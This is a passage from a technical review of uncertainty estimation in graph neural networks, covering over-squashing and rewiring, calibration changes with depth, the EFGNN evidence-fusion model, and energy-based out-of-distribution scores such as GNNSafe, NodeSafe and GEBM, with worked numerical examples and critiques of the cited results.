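**Width** affects the bound only through the first factor. If $p$ and $w$ are both 1, the tree's bound is 1/768, which is also its exact sensitivity. With 64 numbers per embedding and a largest weight of 0.1, the first factor is about 10,700 and the bound rises to 14. The root may still be insensitive to the leaf, because 14 is only an upper bound. Di Giovanni and colleagues had GCNs copy a label from one node to a distant one, and wider networks succeeded over longer distances. They warn that the factor applies to the whole graph and may lead to overfitting. A larger factor also wouldn't help the detector above, because multiplying every node's contribution to the root by the same number leaves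 the AUROC at 51%.

Adding layers doesn't solve over-squashing in general either. When the number of layers is close to the distance between two poorly connected nodes, the sensitivity of one to the other decays exponentially with that distance unless the weights are large. With many more layers, the gradients vanish if the weights are below a certain size, and the network can't learn. Di Giovanni and colleagues say an intermediate depth might help, but conjecture that no number of layers is enough beyond some distance.

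The graph's shape matters most in their analysis. For two nodes ten links apart, their formulas give a graph factor of 1/38 on a ring with extra cross-links, 1/512 on a plain ring, and about 1/7,200 on a graph that joins a fully linked cluster to a path. The difficulty of the copying task followed the same order for all four kinds of network they tried.

The commute time, which is the expected number of steps for a random walk from one node to the other and back, is a better guide than distance. It equals $2|E|R$, where $|E|$ is the number of links and $R$ is the effective resistance between the nodes if every link were a one-ohm resistor. The tree has 62 links, and a single path of five links joins the root to each leaf, so $R$ is 5 and the commute time is 620 steps. Di Giovanni and colleagues proved that, on average, high effective resistance obstructs the exchange of information, and that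 adding layers does not fix this. Their proof assumes that every path through the network is equally likely to be active, which may not hold after training.

### Faint signals and crowded vectors

The sensitivity bound describes signals that are too weak when they arrive. A vector may also fail because it has to hold too many signals, even if each one is strong. The 2020 tree test involves both problems. Each leaf has a label and a distinct count, the root receives one of the counts, and the network must output the label of the leaf with the matching count. With about as many layers as the tree has levels, there are too few layers for the root's count to reach the leaves and the matching label to return, so all 32 label-count pairs have to reach the root.

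*A Generalization of ViT/MLP-Mixer to Graphs* (2022) attributes the failure of common graph networks on this task, starting at depth 4, to the limited information that an embedding's floating-point numbers can hold. Storage is probably not the whole explanation, because 32 single-precision numbers have 1,024 bits, whereas telling apart all possible matchings when every leaf has a different label takes only about 44 bits at depth 4 and 118 bits at depth 5. Training seems to fail to find a usable encoding even though the vector has enough bits for one.

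*Shortest Path Networks for Graph Property Prediction* (2022) notes that the number of competing leaves doubles with every level while the signal fades, so distance alone cannot explain poor results on this task. An experiment in *Escaping Oversquashing* (2026) helps separate the two effects. Shortening the paths improved accuracy a little, and keeping the signals apart improved it far more. At depth 5, ordinary message passing reached 3.1% accuracy, which is chance. Networks with a virtual node, an extra node linked to all the others, reached about 10.6%. This node puts every leaf two links from the root but pools all their information. Networks with a memory of separately addressable slots stayed near 100%, although they fell to 26% at depth 6.

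Suppose one distant leaf determines the root's label but hardly changes the root's embedding. That embedding is then almost the same whether the leaf is normal, scrambled or missing, and so is any energy, density or evidence score computed from it. The leaf's own embedding may still look unusual, but the root's score doesn't use it.

Crowded vectors can cause the estimate to assign uncertainty to the wrong source. A network at chance on new trees might give each of the 32 labels a probability of 1/32, which would be well calibrated. Several such networks would make the same predictions, so the usual entropy decomposition would count all of their uncertainty as aleatoric. Yet the tree determines the label completely, and a network that retained more information could predict it.

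Insensitivity to distant nodes can also be useful. Di Giovanni and colleagues note that when a task depends only on nearby nodes, ignoring distant ones removes harmful redundancy. By the same reasoning, an unusual but irrelevant leaf can't distort the root's uncertainty estimate.

### Rewiring and global attention

Graph rewiring changes which nodes exchange messages but keeps the nodes and their features. Linking the root directly to one leaf lowers the resistance between them from 5 to 5/6 and gives the leaf a weight of 1/4 after one layer, but choosing that link requires knowing which leaf matters. Linking the root to all 32 leaves gives each a weight of 1/35 after one layer, about 22 times 1/768, but lowers the root's own weight from 1/3 to 1/35. If the root were the strange node, its embedding would then show much less of its strangeness.

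Rewiring methods differ in where they put new links. Stochastic Discrete Ricci Flow (SDRF) and Batch Ollivier-Ricci Flow (BORF) add them near links with strongly negative curvature, which tend to be bottlenecks because their two ends have few neighbours or short cycles in common. A link inside the binary tree has a curvature of −0.67 under the formula in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021). Expander Graph Propagation (EGP) alternates between the original links and those of a sparse graph in which all nodes are close together.

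Other methods try to raise the Cheeger constant, which is low when few links join two large parts of a graph. The constant is the lowest ratio, over all ways of splitting the graph in two, of links across the split to link ends in the smaller part. Cutting the tree just below the root gives a ratio of 1/61. The constant is closely related to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, which also governs how fast averaging makes embeddings alike. Giraldo and colleagues conclude that relieving over-squashing this way necessarily worsens over-smoothing. Their theory covers only linear networks, so learned weights or skip connections might reduce the trade-off.

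Global attention lets every node receive messages from every other, with learned weights. Di Giovanni and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of rewiring. With equal weights, a single layer would give all 63 nodes of the tree the same value, so the method depends on learning weights that favour the right nodes. In *Attending to Graph Transformers* (2023), a network with global attention fitted the tree task's training set even at depth 6, while ordinary graph networks failed to fit it at depth 4. The paper calls the task idealised and of limited practical relevance. The computation needed for full attention also grows with the square of the number of nodes, as Sharifi and Shirazi (2026) note in *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*. On Cora, one attention layer would compute about 7.3 million weights, more than 1,300 for every citation link.

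An option that requires less computation is to connect each node directly to those within a few links. In *Rewiring with Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), extending that range by one link let the network solve trees one level deeper.

### Does over-squashing matter in practice?

Kormann and colleagues doubt that over-squashing matters much either. They suspect that distant nodes are often uninformative, and argue that bottlenecks probably separate groups with different labels anyway and that a network seldom needs to consider a whole neighbourhood jointly. They concede that nobody has investigated the relation between bottlenecks and labels.

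They tested three rewiring methods on networks with 2 to 64 layers. The table gives the highest accuracy across these depths, in percent. The first four datasets require a label for each node, and the last three require a label for each whole graph.

| Dataset | No rewiring | EGP | BORF | SDRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.1 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Photo | 86.0 | 77.9 | 82.0 | 85.8 |
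| Computers | 77.7 | 81.3 | out of memory | 76.1 |
| Mutag | 88.2 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Enzymes | 60.6 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 |
| Proteins | 66.5 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 |

No method improves accuracy consistently. On the node datasets, every network did best with two layers, and a plain GCN with two layers can't use information from more than two links away. This is good evidence that these benchmarks don't need distant information, but it can't show whether the networks could carry that information if it were needed. The gain of about six points on Proteins suggests that classifying whole graphs may be different.

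Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025) find a similar division in *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*. They approximate one node's share of all influence on another by counting the routes between them, then fit an exponential curve to the change in that share as layers are added. They count a pair as over-squashed if the share decays, which was true of 47% to 63% of pairs on six graph-classification datasets, but only 1.5% on Cora and 0.2% on Citeseer.

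Those low figures depend partly on the definition. The curve starts at a depth equal to the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two nodes. The diameter is 19 for the part of Cora they used. It is 10 for the binary tree, where a leaf's share of influence on the root keeps rising from 10 layers onward. Saber and Salehi-Abari's measure would therefore not count the leaf and root as over-squashed, even though the leaf's weight after five layers is 1/768.

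To estimate the causal effect of rewiring, they compared each graph with its rewired version. On whole-graph tasks, DIGL, which links nodes that a diffusion process connects closely, reduced over-squashing the most. It cut the share of over-squashed pairs by 40 percentage points on average, but accuracy fell by 5.6%. FoSR, which adds links to raise the smallest non-zero Laplacian eigenvalue, cut the share by only 1.4 points, and accuracy rose by 5.6%. On node datasets, rewiring often made over-squashing worse. DIGL raised the share on Cora by 64 points, yet accuracy improved by 1.3%.

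The before-and-after comparison supports a causal claim about over-squashing, but not about accuracy. Saber and Salehi-Abari took the accuracy changes from earlier papers and only correlated them with the measured effects. Rewiring may change accuracy for other reasons, such as smoothing or a different mix of neighbours.

### Uncertainty estimates before and after rewiring

The same difficulty affects the most relevant test of uncertainty, by Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*. They modelled how strongly random variation at different nodes should be correlated, removed links between weakly correlated nodes and added links between strongly correlated ones. They then trained a plain GCN on the new graph and ran a leave-out-class test. AUROC rose on all four heterophilic graphs they rewired:

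| Dataset | Original graph | Rewired graph |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| Tolokers | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Questions | 44.4% | 56.6% |
| Roman-Empire | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Rewiring also made a neighbour's class 1.8 to 2.9 times as informative about a node's own class, which could explain the gains without any change in over-squashing. Xu and Markovich did not measure over-squashing, so the claim that it degrades uncertainty estimates is an inference from the sensitivity bound and the tree experiments.

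Rewiring can also harm calibration if the graph changes after training. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) randomly rewired 75% of the links in the test graph, and calibration error on Minesweeper doubled from 0.07 to 0.14. Dividing all logits by one well-chosen constant reduced it to 0.03 or less. Random rewiring is harsher than rewiring designed to relieve over-squashing, but the result is a reason to check calibration in methods such as that of Giraldo and colleagues, which rewires the graph during training and restores the original for testing.

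## How prediction confidence changes as a graph network gets deeper

Each extra layer brings in information from more distant nodes, which may make one paper's topic clearer and another's harder to identify. In *Uncertainty-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects confidence and built EFGNN, a network that combines predictions from several depths.

### The best depth differs between classes

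Chen and colleagues first experimented on Citeseer, whose papers fall into six topics. They recorded the probability that the network gave to each paper's correct topic and compared depths within each topic. This probability was highest with 2 layers for one topic, 4 for another, 8 for three topics and 10 for the last, so no single depth was best for every topic. They can't choose the depth by topic, because the topic is what the network has to predict, so they combine depths instead.

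The probability a network assigns to the correct topic depends on both its confidence and its accuracy, so a network that is confidently wrong scores low. A network can also score high on one topic's papers only because it assigns every paper to that topic, in which case it would score low on all the others. This could partly explain the results at 8 and 10 layers, because in a later experiment an 8-layer GCN was only 30.2% accurate on Citeseer, compared with 70.8% for a two-layer one.

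### Flatter probabilities in deeper networks

The second experiment compared GCNs with 2, 8, 16 and 32 layers on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and two product graphs, Photo and Computers. For each node, Chen and colleagues computed the standard deviation of its class probabilities. With seven classes, this is 0.35 if one class has probability 1, 0.10 if one class has 0.4 and the others 0.1 each, and 0 if all seven are equal. Two-layer networks gave most nodes relatively high values. At 16 and 32 layers the values moved towards zero, so the classes had almost equal probabilities.

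Accuracy also collapsed. On Citeseer it was 18.3% with 16 layers, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six topics. Low confidence is appropriate for such a network and can even be well calibrated, as on the tree task, but it doesn't help in deciding which predictions to trust. If the network assigns every paper the same probabilities, any score computed from them separates hard papers from easy ones with an AUROC of 50%.

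Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro (2019), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, warned that a classifier that guesses at random from the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. On a social network with four classes, one of their graph neural networks had an accuracy of 27.6%, barely above chance, and a calibration error of only 3.2%. When they counted only predictions with confidence above 50%, the calibration error was 30.8%.

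The same problem affects the earlier study of depth in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, which tested GCNs and GATs with 1 to 10 layers. Calibration error fell between two and three layers, rose until five or six, and then fell again while accuracy dropped sharply. The paper's explanation is that a network with over-smoothed embeddings probably predicts the class frequencies of the training set for every node. If the test set has similar frequencies, the calibration error is low.

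However, flat probabilities don't prove that information is gone. The same paper tested SGC, a GCN without activation functions. On Citeseer, SGC had an accuracy of 72.5% and a calibration error of 53.6%. Since the network was underconfident, its average confidence must have been about 19%, just above the 16.7% of a uniform guess. Its probabilities were almost equal, but the highest was usually for the correct topic. Dividing all logits by one constant, a correction called temperature scaling, reduced the calibration error to 4.5%.

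Flattening alone is not enough to identify its cause. Chen and colleagues attribute it to over-smoothing, but the zero-collapse that Park and colleagues found in badly initialised networks would look the same. If the final embeddings shrink to zero, the logits contain only the last layer's constant terms, so every node gets the same probabilities.

### Adding up evidence from every hop

EFGNN first averages the input features repeatedly, with no weight matrices between rounds, and keeps the result of every round. The vector after round $l$, or hop $l$, contains information from up to $l$ links away. During training, EFGNN blanks out the vectors of randomly chosen nodes so that it doesn't depend on one particular hop. A small two-layer network, shared across all hops, then turns each vector into evidence for each class. This network ends with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, which keeps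 the evidence positive.

With $K$ classes and evidence $e_k^{(l)}$ for class $k$ at hop $l$, the uncertainty at that hop is

$$u^{(l)} = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e_k^{(l)}}$$

which is 1 if there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows. EFGNN then combines the hops by cumulative belief fusion, which simply adds their evidence:

$$\hat e_k = \sum_{l=1}^{L} e_k^{(l)}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\hat e_k + 1}{K + \sum_j \hat e_j}, \qquad \hat u = \frac{K}{K + \sum_j \hat e_j}$$

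For two hops, the fused uncertainty can also be written as $u^{(1)}u^{(2)} / (u^{(1)} + u^{(2)} - u^{(1)}u^{(2)})$. Suppose there are two topics, and a paper's first hop favours one while its second hop favours the other:

| | Evidence | Probabilities | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | (6, 0) | 0.875, 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Hop 2 | (1, 3) | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fused | (7, 3) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.17 |

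Although the hops disagree, the fused uncertainty is lower than either hop's. Chen and colleagues prove that fusion never gives a higher uncertainty than any single hop. The disagreement affects only the probabilities, lowering the first topic's from 0.875 to 0.67.

Adding evidence makes sense if it comes from separate observations, but the hops overlap because each round averages the results of the previous one. If eight hops contained much the same information and each gave evidence of (6, 0), the fused uncertainty would be 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a single hop. EFGNN trains on the fused evidence, so it may learn to produce less evidence at each hop, but the fusion rule does not correct for overlap.

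The rule also works poorly for unusual nodes. Suppose a paper with scrambled words gets evidence of (0.2, 0.2) at the first hop, an uncertainty of 0.83. By the fourth hop, averaging has made its vector look normal, and it gets (10, 0), an uncertainty of 0.17. Fusing these two hops gives 0.16, so the high uncertainty from the first hop is lost. The sum also begins at hop 1, so it includes the paper's own words only after they have been mixed with its neighbours'.

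The training loss has three terms, all computed from the fused evidence. The main one is the evidence cross-entropy, $\psi(\hat\alpha_0) - \psi(\hat\alpha_y)$. Here $\hat\alpha_k$ and $\hat\alpha_0$ are the Dirichlet parameters and their sum for the fused evidence, $y$ is the correct class, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. For the fused paper above, this term is 0.43 if the first topic is correct and 1.19 if the second is. (The paper abbreviates it as ECE, the usual abbreviation for expected calibration error, which is a different quantity.)

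A dissonance term penalises strong evidence that is evenly split between classes. With three classes, Dirichlet parameters of (6, 6, 6) get a penalty of 0.83, while (21, 2, 2), which strongly favours one class, and (1.1, 1.1, 1.1), which has almost no evidence, both get about 0.09. The last term leaves out the evidence for the correct class and pushes the remaining evidence towards zero by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Dirichlet distribution with no evidence.

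The dissonance term seems questionable for uncertainty estimates, because evenly split evidence is the right output for a paper that fits two topics. No term trains the network on unfamiliar nodes, so if it assigns them little evidence, that is a by-product of training on familiar ones.

### What fusion gains

Chen and colleagues compared EFGNN with 16 other networks on eight datasets. EFGNN had the highest accuracy on five and the second highest on the other three. It also tolerated depth, reaching 85.4% accuracy on Cora with 64 hops, while a 64-layer GCN reached 28.7%.

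The table compares an 8-hop EFGNN with versions that use evidence from only one hop, and with an 8-layer GCN. All values are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | GCN, 8 layers | EFGNN, hop 8 only | EFGNN, best single hop | EFGNN, all hops fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.5 | 82.2 | 83.3 (hop 2) | 85.2 |
| Citeseer | 30.2 | 71.3 | 72.5 (hop 2) | 73.3 |
| PubMed | 61.2 | 80.5 | 81.1 (hops 5 and 6) | 82.4 |
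| Computers | 67.7 | 79.4 | 84.0 (hop 2) | 84.5 |
| Photo | 82.4 | 87.7 | 92.9 (hop 2) | 93.8 |

In a separate ablation, replacing the fusion with the last hop's output lowered performance by 1.9 to 6.2 points, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of how much fusion matters. But the last hop is a weak baseline, and fusion beats the best single hop by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. That margin is slightly understated because the best hop was picked by its test accuracy. Removing the dissonance term lowered performance by 0.7 to 4.2 points, and removing the divergence term lowered it by 0.2 to 3.6.

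In the table, the hop-8 version and the 8-layer GCN average over neighbours the same number of times and with the same matrix, but on Citeseer the hop-8 version reaches 71.3% accuracy and the GCN only 30.2%. The main difference is that the GCN has to train a weight matrix at every layer. Training difficulties therefore probably account for most of the accuracy the GCN loses at eight layers, and quite possibly for much of its flattening.

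There is less evidence on uncertainty than on accuracy. In the most useful result, Chen and colleagues kept only the nodes below an uncertainty threshold, and accuracy rose on all five datasets as they lowered the threshold. The score therefore tends to be higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. They report neither calibration error nor AUROC, so it is hard to tell whether the score separates them better than other methods would.

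They also added Gaussian noise to the test nodes' features, and EFGNN usually gave the noisy versions higher uncertainty. On Photo, however, the test set contains 95% of all nodes, so nearly all of a noisy node's neighbours were noisy too. This is a much easier case than a single odd paper among normal ones.

Two other results are weaker than they look. The average fused uncertainty was lower than that of any single hop, but adding evidence across hops guarantees this whether or not the predictions improve. EFGNN's class probabilities stayed far apart even with 32 hops, but Chen and colleagues computed them for this comparison by applying softmax to the evidence, which can exaggerate the differences between classes. In the two-topic example, softmax turns evidence of (7, 3) into a probability of 0.98, whereas EFGNN's own formula gives 0.67. This exaggeration can grow as more hops are added.

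### Underconfidence in shallow networks

The two-layer GCN is the confident model in these experiments, but its confidence is usually too low for its accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Be Confident! Towards Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks via Confidence Calibration*, tested GCNs and GATs on four citation graphs and found that accuracy exceeded confidence across most of the range. With 20 labelled papers per topic, the GCN's calibration error was 13.5% on Cora, 12.5% on Citeseer, 5.9% on PubMed and 19.9% on CoraFull, a larger version of Cora. The underconfidence surprised them, because modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and they said they could only partly explain it.

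Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, found the same tendency on six of seven graphs. On the seventh, Coauthor Physics, the GCN was well calibrated. An image classifier they trained for comparison was overconfident. Within a graph, calibration was better for labelled nodes and their direct neighbours, and for nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their predicted class.

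Underconfidence doesn't seem to be inherent in message passing, because it depends heavily on training. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* reports that a four-layer GCN on Cora was still underconfident when its accuracy levelled off, after about 150 passes through the training data. It became overconfident between 200 and 300 passes, and by 400 its calibration error had risen to 7.8%, with almost no change in accuracy. The paper also reports a calibration error of 23.5% for a standard GCN on Cora, ten percentage points higher than Wang and colleagues found at nearly the same accuracy.

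Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, trace part of the problem to weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small. They show that at each training step, decay in the last layer has the same effect as dividing the logits by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \eta\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Since $\tau$ is greater than 1, the probabilities become flatter. A single step does very little (with $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.005$, $\tau$ is 1.00005), so a visible effect has to build up over many steps.

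Their remedy, SCAR, reduces weight decay in the last layer only. After training, it also moves each node's final embedding part of the way towards the last layer's weight vector for the predicted class. Either change alone lowered a GCN's calibration error on Citeseer from 12.5% to below 5%.

Kormann and colleagues found that GCNII, a network built for depth, can keep its accuracy over 64 layers. It can still be badly underconfident, with a calibration error on Cora of 35.5%, far worse than a GCN's. SCAR cut this error to 9.8% with changes at the last layer. Huang and colleagues didn't vary GCNII's depth, so it is unclear how much of the original error came from depth. In *SimCalib*, Tang, Wu and colleagues propose a link between over-smoothing and calibration, on the grounds that neighbour agreement and relative numbers of links matter for both, but they didn't vary depth either.

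SCAR's second change could be harmful for unfamiliar nodes. It pulls every node towards its predicted class, most strongly when the node is not a direct neighbour of a labelled one. On familiar data this corrects a bias, since predictions for those nodes tend to be the most underconfident. But it would also raise confidence for a paper on a topic missing from the training set, possibly by more than for most other nodes.

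## Energy scores computed from logits

Two-layer graph networks are usually underconfident on papers similar to those in the training set, but they can be extremely confident on papers unlike them. Fuchsgruber and colleagues replaced node features with increasingly strong Gaussian noise in several kinds of graph network. Confidence rose towards its maximum and the energy score fell, so the noisy nodes were scored as the most familiar. They point out that this doesn't contradict earlier findings of underconfidence, which concern data similar to the training set.

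An embedding can lie far from every training embedding, so that a distance score would flag it, while the logits computed from it still give a very low energy. In that case, the embedding is not the source of the error.

### Why logits grow far from the training data

Suppose a network classifies papers into two topics and its final embedding is a single number $z$. The logits are $(z, -z)$, and training papers have values near 2 for the first topic and near −2 for the second. A typical paper on the first topic has an energy of −2.0. Halfway between the topics, at $z = 0$, the energy is higher, at −0.7, which correctly indicates more uncertainty. But the energy falls to −10 at $z = 10$ and −100 at $z = 100$, even though no training paper has a value near either.

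The same happens with any affine map $f = Wz + b$. If an embedding starts at $z_0$ and moves a distance $t$ in direction $u$, the logit of class $k$ becomes

$$f_k(z_0 + tu) = f_k(z_0) + t\, w_k \cdot u$$

where $w_k$ is row $k$ of $W$. Energy is never higher than minus the largest logit, so it falls without limit if $w_k \cdot u$ is positive for even one class. If it is negative for every class, energy rises in direction $u$ but falls in the opposite direction. At least half of all directions that change the logits therefore lead to ever lower energy. With seven topics whose weight vectors are at right angles to each other, the share is 127 out of 128.

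This matters only if an unusual input produces a distant embedding, which it usually does in a ReLU network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses the fact that such a network eventually behaves like a single affine function as an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

When an input to a ReLU network is scaled far beyond the training data, its embedding moves along a straight line and the logits grow in proportion. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that these networks almost always make high-confidence predictions there.

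Averaging over neighbours is linear, so a GCN on a fixed graph is also a ReLU network in this sense, and the straight-line result in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* applies to it. The noise in these tests is easily strong enough for this to matter. In CoraML, a citation graph of 2,995 papers on seven topics, a paper has on average about 50 of 2,879 possible words. If the features are zeros and ones, its feature vector has a length of about 7, while a vector of Gaussian noise with 2,879 entries has a length of about 54.

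### An energy without a density

The usual justification for energy as epistemic uncertainty is that it represents a density. If $p(z) = e^{-E(z)}/Z$ is the density of familiar embeddings, then high energy means low density. This requires the normalising constant

$$Z = \int \sum_k e^{w_k \cdot z + b_k}\, dz$$

to be finite. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that it never is. Take any one class $k$ and consider only the embeddings with $w_k \cdot z \ge 0$. They fill at least half of the space, which is an infinite volume, and at each of them the integrand is at least $e^{b_k}$. The integral is therefore infinite for any weights, and no amount of training can repair it. (Embeddings that come straight out of a ReLU have no negative entries, which makes the region smaller, but the integral is still infinite unless every entry of $W$ is negative.)

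The proof applies in the limit of infinite distance, so it doesn't imply that energy ranks nearby nodes badly. On CoraML, energy detected papers on left-out topics with an AUROC of 89.9%. For papers with Gaussian features, the AUROC was 25.7%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes another weakness, which can arise without any unusual input. As with the logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) earlier, adding a constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities. The classification loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the level of the logits. Some of the variation in energy between familiar nodes may therefore be unrelated to how familiar they are.

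### GNNSafe: averaging energy over neighbours

GNNSafe, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, computes each node's energy from the logits of an ordinary graph network and then spreads it over the graph. Each round applies

$$E_v \leftarrow \alpha E_v + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} E_u$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the node's own energy. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a paper with an energy of −2 whose neighbours average −8 moves to −5. There is nothing to train, so the method works post hoc on an existing network.

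Wu and colleagues reason that linked nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so a node's neighbours are evidence about whether the node is familiar. They prove that each round of propagation moves a node's energy towards its neighbours' average, and suggest that this can widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar nodes. The proof does not show that the gap widens. That depends on which nodes are linked, as it did when the network averaged features.

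The CoraML results fit this. GNNSafe raised the AUROC from 89.9% to 91.6% for papers on a left-out topic, which mostly cite each other. For word noise (each word present with probability one half, in a random half of all papers), it lowered the AUROC from 58.6% to 53.4%. For Gaussian noise, the AUROC rose from 25.7% to 35.3%, but this is hardly an improvement in detection, because the ranking was inverted and averaging over randomly chosen neighbours moved the AUROC towards the chance level of 50%.

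Wu and colleagues also offer a version for cases where examples of unfamiliar nodes are available during training. It adds a loss that pushes the energy of familiar nodes below one threshold and the energy of unfamiliar nodes above another. They argue that this need not harm classification, which is plausible because adding the same constant to all of a node's logits changes its energy but not its class probabilities.

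Yang and colleagues see the same freedom as a problem for GNNSafe, because a node with an extreme energy also distorts its neighbours' scores. Their method, NodeSafe, adds one training penalty that makes the lengths of the logit vectors more equal across nodes and another that makes the sums of their logits more equal. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar Cora papers each method accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

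| Method | Altered links | Interpolated features | Left-out topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 88.7 | 65.8 | 41.1 |
| GNNSafe | 73.2 | 38.9 | 30.8 |
| NodeSafe | 25.6 | 23.1 | 29.4 |

The gain over GNNSafe is large for altered links and small for left-out topics. In the theory behind the method, Yang and colleagues state that negative energy cannot exceed $\log C + M/\sqrt{C}$ for $C$ classes and logit vectors of length $M$, but this limit is incorrect. Logits of (10, 0) have length 10 and a negative energy of 10.0, while the formula gives a limit of 7.8. A looser limit of $M + \log C$ does hold, so equal lengths still keep energy within bounds. But the penalties act on nodes seen in training and the last layer remains affine, so a very distant node can still get a much longer logit vector at test time.

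### GEBM: removing the graph and correcting the logits

Fuchsgruber and colleagues' graph energy-based model (GEBM) changes both the logits and the way energy spreads. It is also post hoc and does not change the network's predictions.

GEBM first runs the trained network with all links removed, so that each paper's embedding and logits depend only on its own words. Fuchsgruber and colleagues removed the links because, with them in place, corrupted features also changed the energies of clean nodes, making clean and corrupted nodes hard to separate. Removing the links prevents this contamination by averaging, also seen in the three-paper example, at this stage.

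The next step corrects the logits. For each class, GEBM fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of that class's training nodes, taken from the layer before the logits, and adds its log density:

$$\hat f_k = f_k + \gamma \log \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the mean and covariance of class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. A logit grows at most in proportion to distance, while the log of a Gaussian falls with the square of distance, so the correction always outweighs the logit at large enough distances. In the two-topic example, with a variance of 1 for each topic and $\gamma = 1$, the energies change as follows.

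| $z$ | Plain energy | Corrected energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.6 |
| 10 | −10 | 22.9 |
| 100 | −100 | 4,703 |

The corrected energy is lowest at 3, not at the training average of 2, because the logits still lower the energy farther out. Multiplying $e^{f_k}$ by a Gaussian gives another Gaussian with its centre shifted to $\mu_k + \Sigma_k w_k/\gamma$. Its integral is finite, so the corrected energy does correspond to a density.

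GEBM then computes three energies from the corrected logits. The independent energy applies the ordinary formula to each node alone. The local energy averages each class's logits over neighbours before summing over classes. The group energy sums over classes first, then averages the resulting energies over neighbours, as GNNSafe does.

When neighbours disagree, it matters whether averaging comes before or after computing the energy. Suppose two linked papers have corrected logits of (5, 0) and (0, 5), and averaging gives each paper and its neighbour equal weight. Averaging the logits first gives both papers (2.5, 2.5) and a local energy of −3.19. Computing the energies first gives −5.01 for each paper, so their average, the group energy, is also −5.01. If both papers had logits of (5, 0), the local and group energies would both be −5.01, so only the local energy differs between agreement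 and disagreement.

With the same averaging weights, the local energy is never lower than the group energy, and the difference grows with disagreement. It is debatable whether that difference is epistemic, because a paper that draws equally on two topics may have neighbours in both, and more training data would not make its topic less ambiguous.

In the theory, the final score is a soft maximum of the three energies, $\log(e^{E_1} + e^{E_2} + e^{E_3})$, which is high if any one of them is high. The experiments use the sum of the energies instead, which Fuchsgruber and colleagues found worked better. The experiments also use ten rounds of averaging at $\alpha = 0.5$.

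### Separating the effects of averaging from those of the last layer

Testing the parts of GEBM separately helps locate the failures. The table gives AUROC in percent on CoraML, with unfamiliar papers absent from the graph during training. In the mixed-neighbours test, the network trains on papers whose neighbours mostly share their topic. The half of papers with the smallest share of same-topic neighbours counts as unfamiliar.

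| Score | Left-out topics | Word noise | Gaussian noise | Mixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 89.9 | 58.6 | 25.7 | 71.2 |
| GNNSafe | 91.6 | 53.4 | 35.3 | 73.1 |
| Independent energy | 81.8 | 99.5 | 96.3 | 69.0 |
| Local energy | 87.5 | 57.9 | 63.1 | 81.3 |
| Group energy | 92.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 | 71.8 |
| GEBM without Gaussian correction | 92.2 | 72.3 | 1.2 | 74.3 |
| GEBM | 91.6 | 94.5 | 86.4 | 76.7 |

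The most informative result here is the 1.2% AUROC for the version of GEBM that starts from logits computed without the graph. Message passing has not diluted the noise in these embeddings, yet the score ranks almost every noisy paper as more familiar than a clean one. Reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 98.8%, so the logits separate the two groups almost perfectly, but the energy formula ranks them in the wrong order. Adding the Gaussian correction raises the AUROC to 86.4%. The last layer causes this failure, and removing the graph makes it worse because averaging had partly hidden it.

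Averaging over neighbours causes a different loss. The group energy includes the Gaussian correction and differs from the independent energy only in this averaging, but it reaches 63.7% on Gaussian noise, compared with 96.3% for the independent energy. The noisy papers are a random half of the graph, so clean and noisy papers have about the same number of noisy neighbours, and only a paper's own share of the average distinguishes the two groups.

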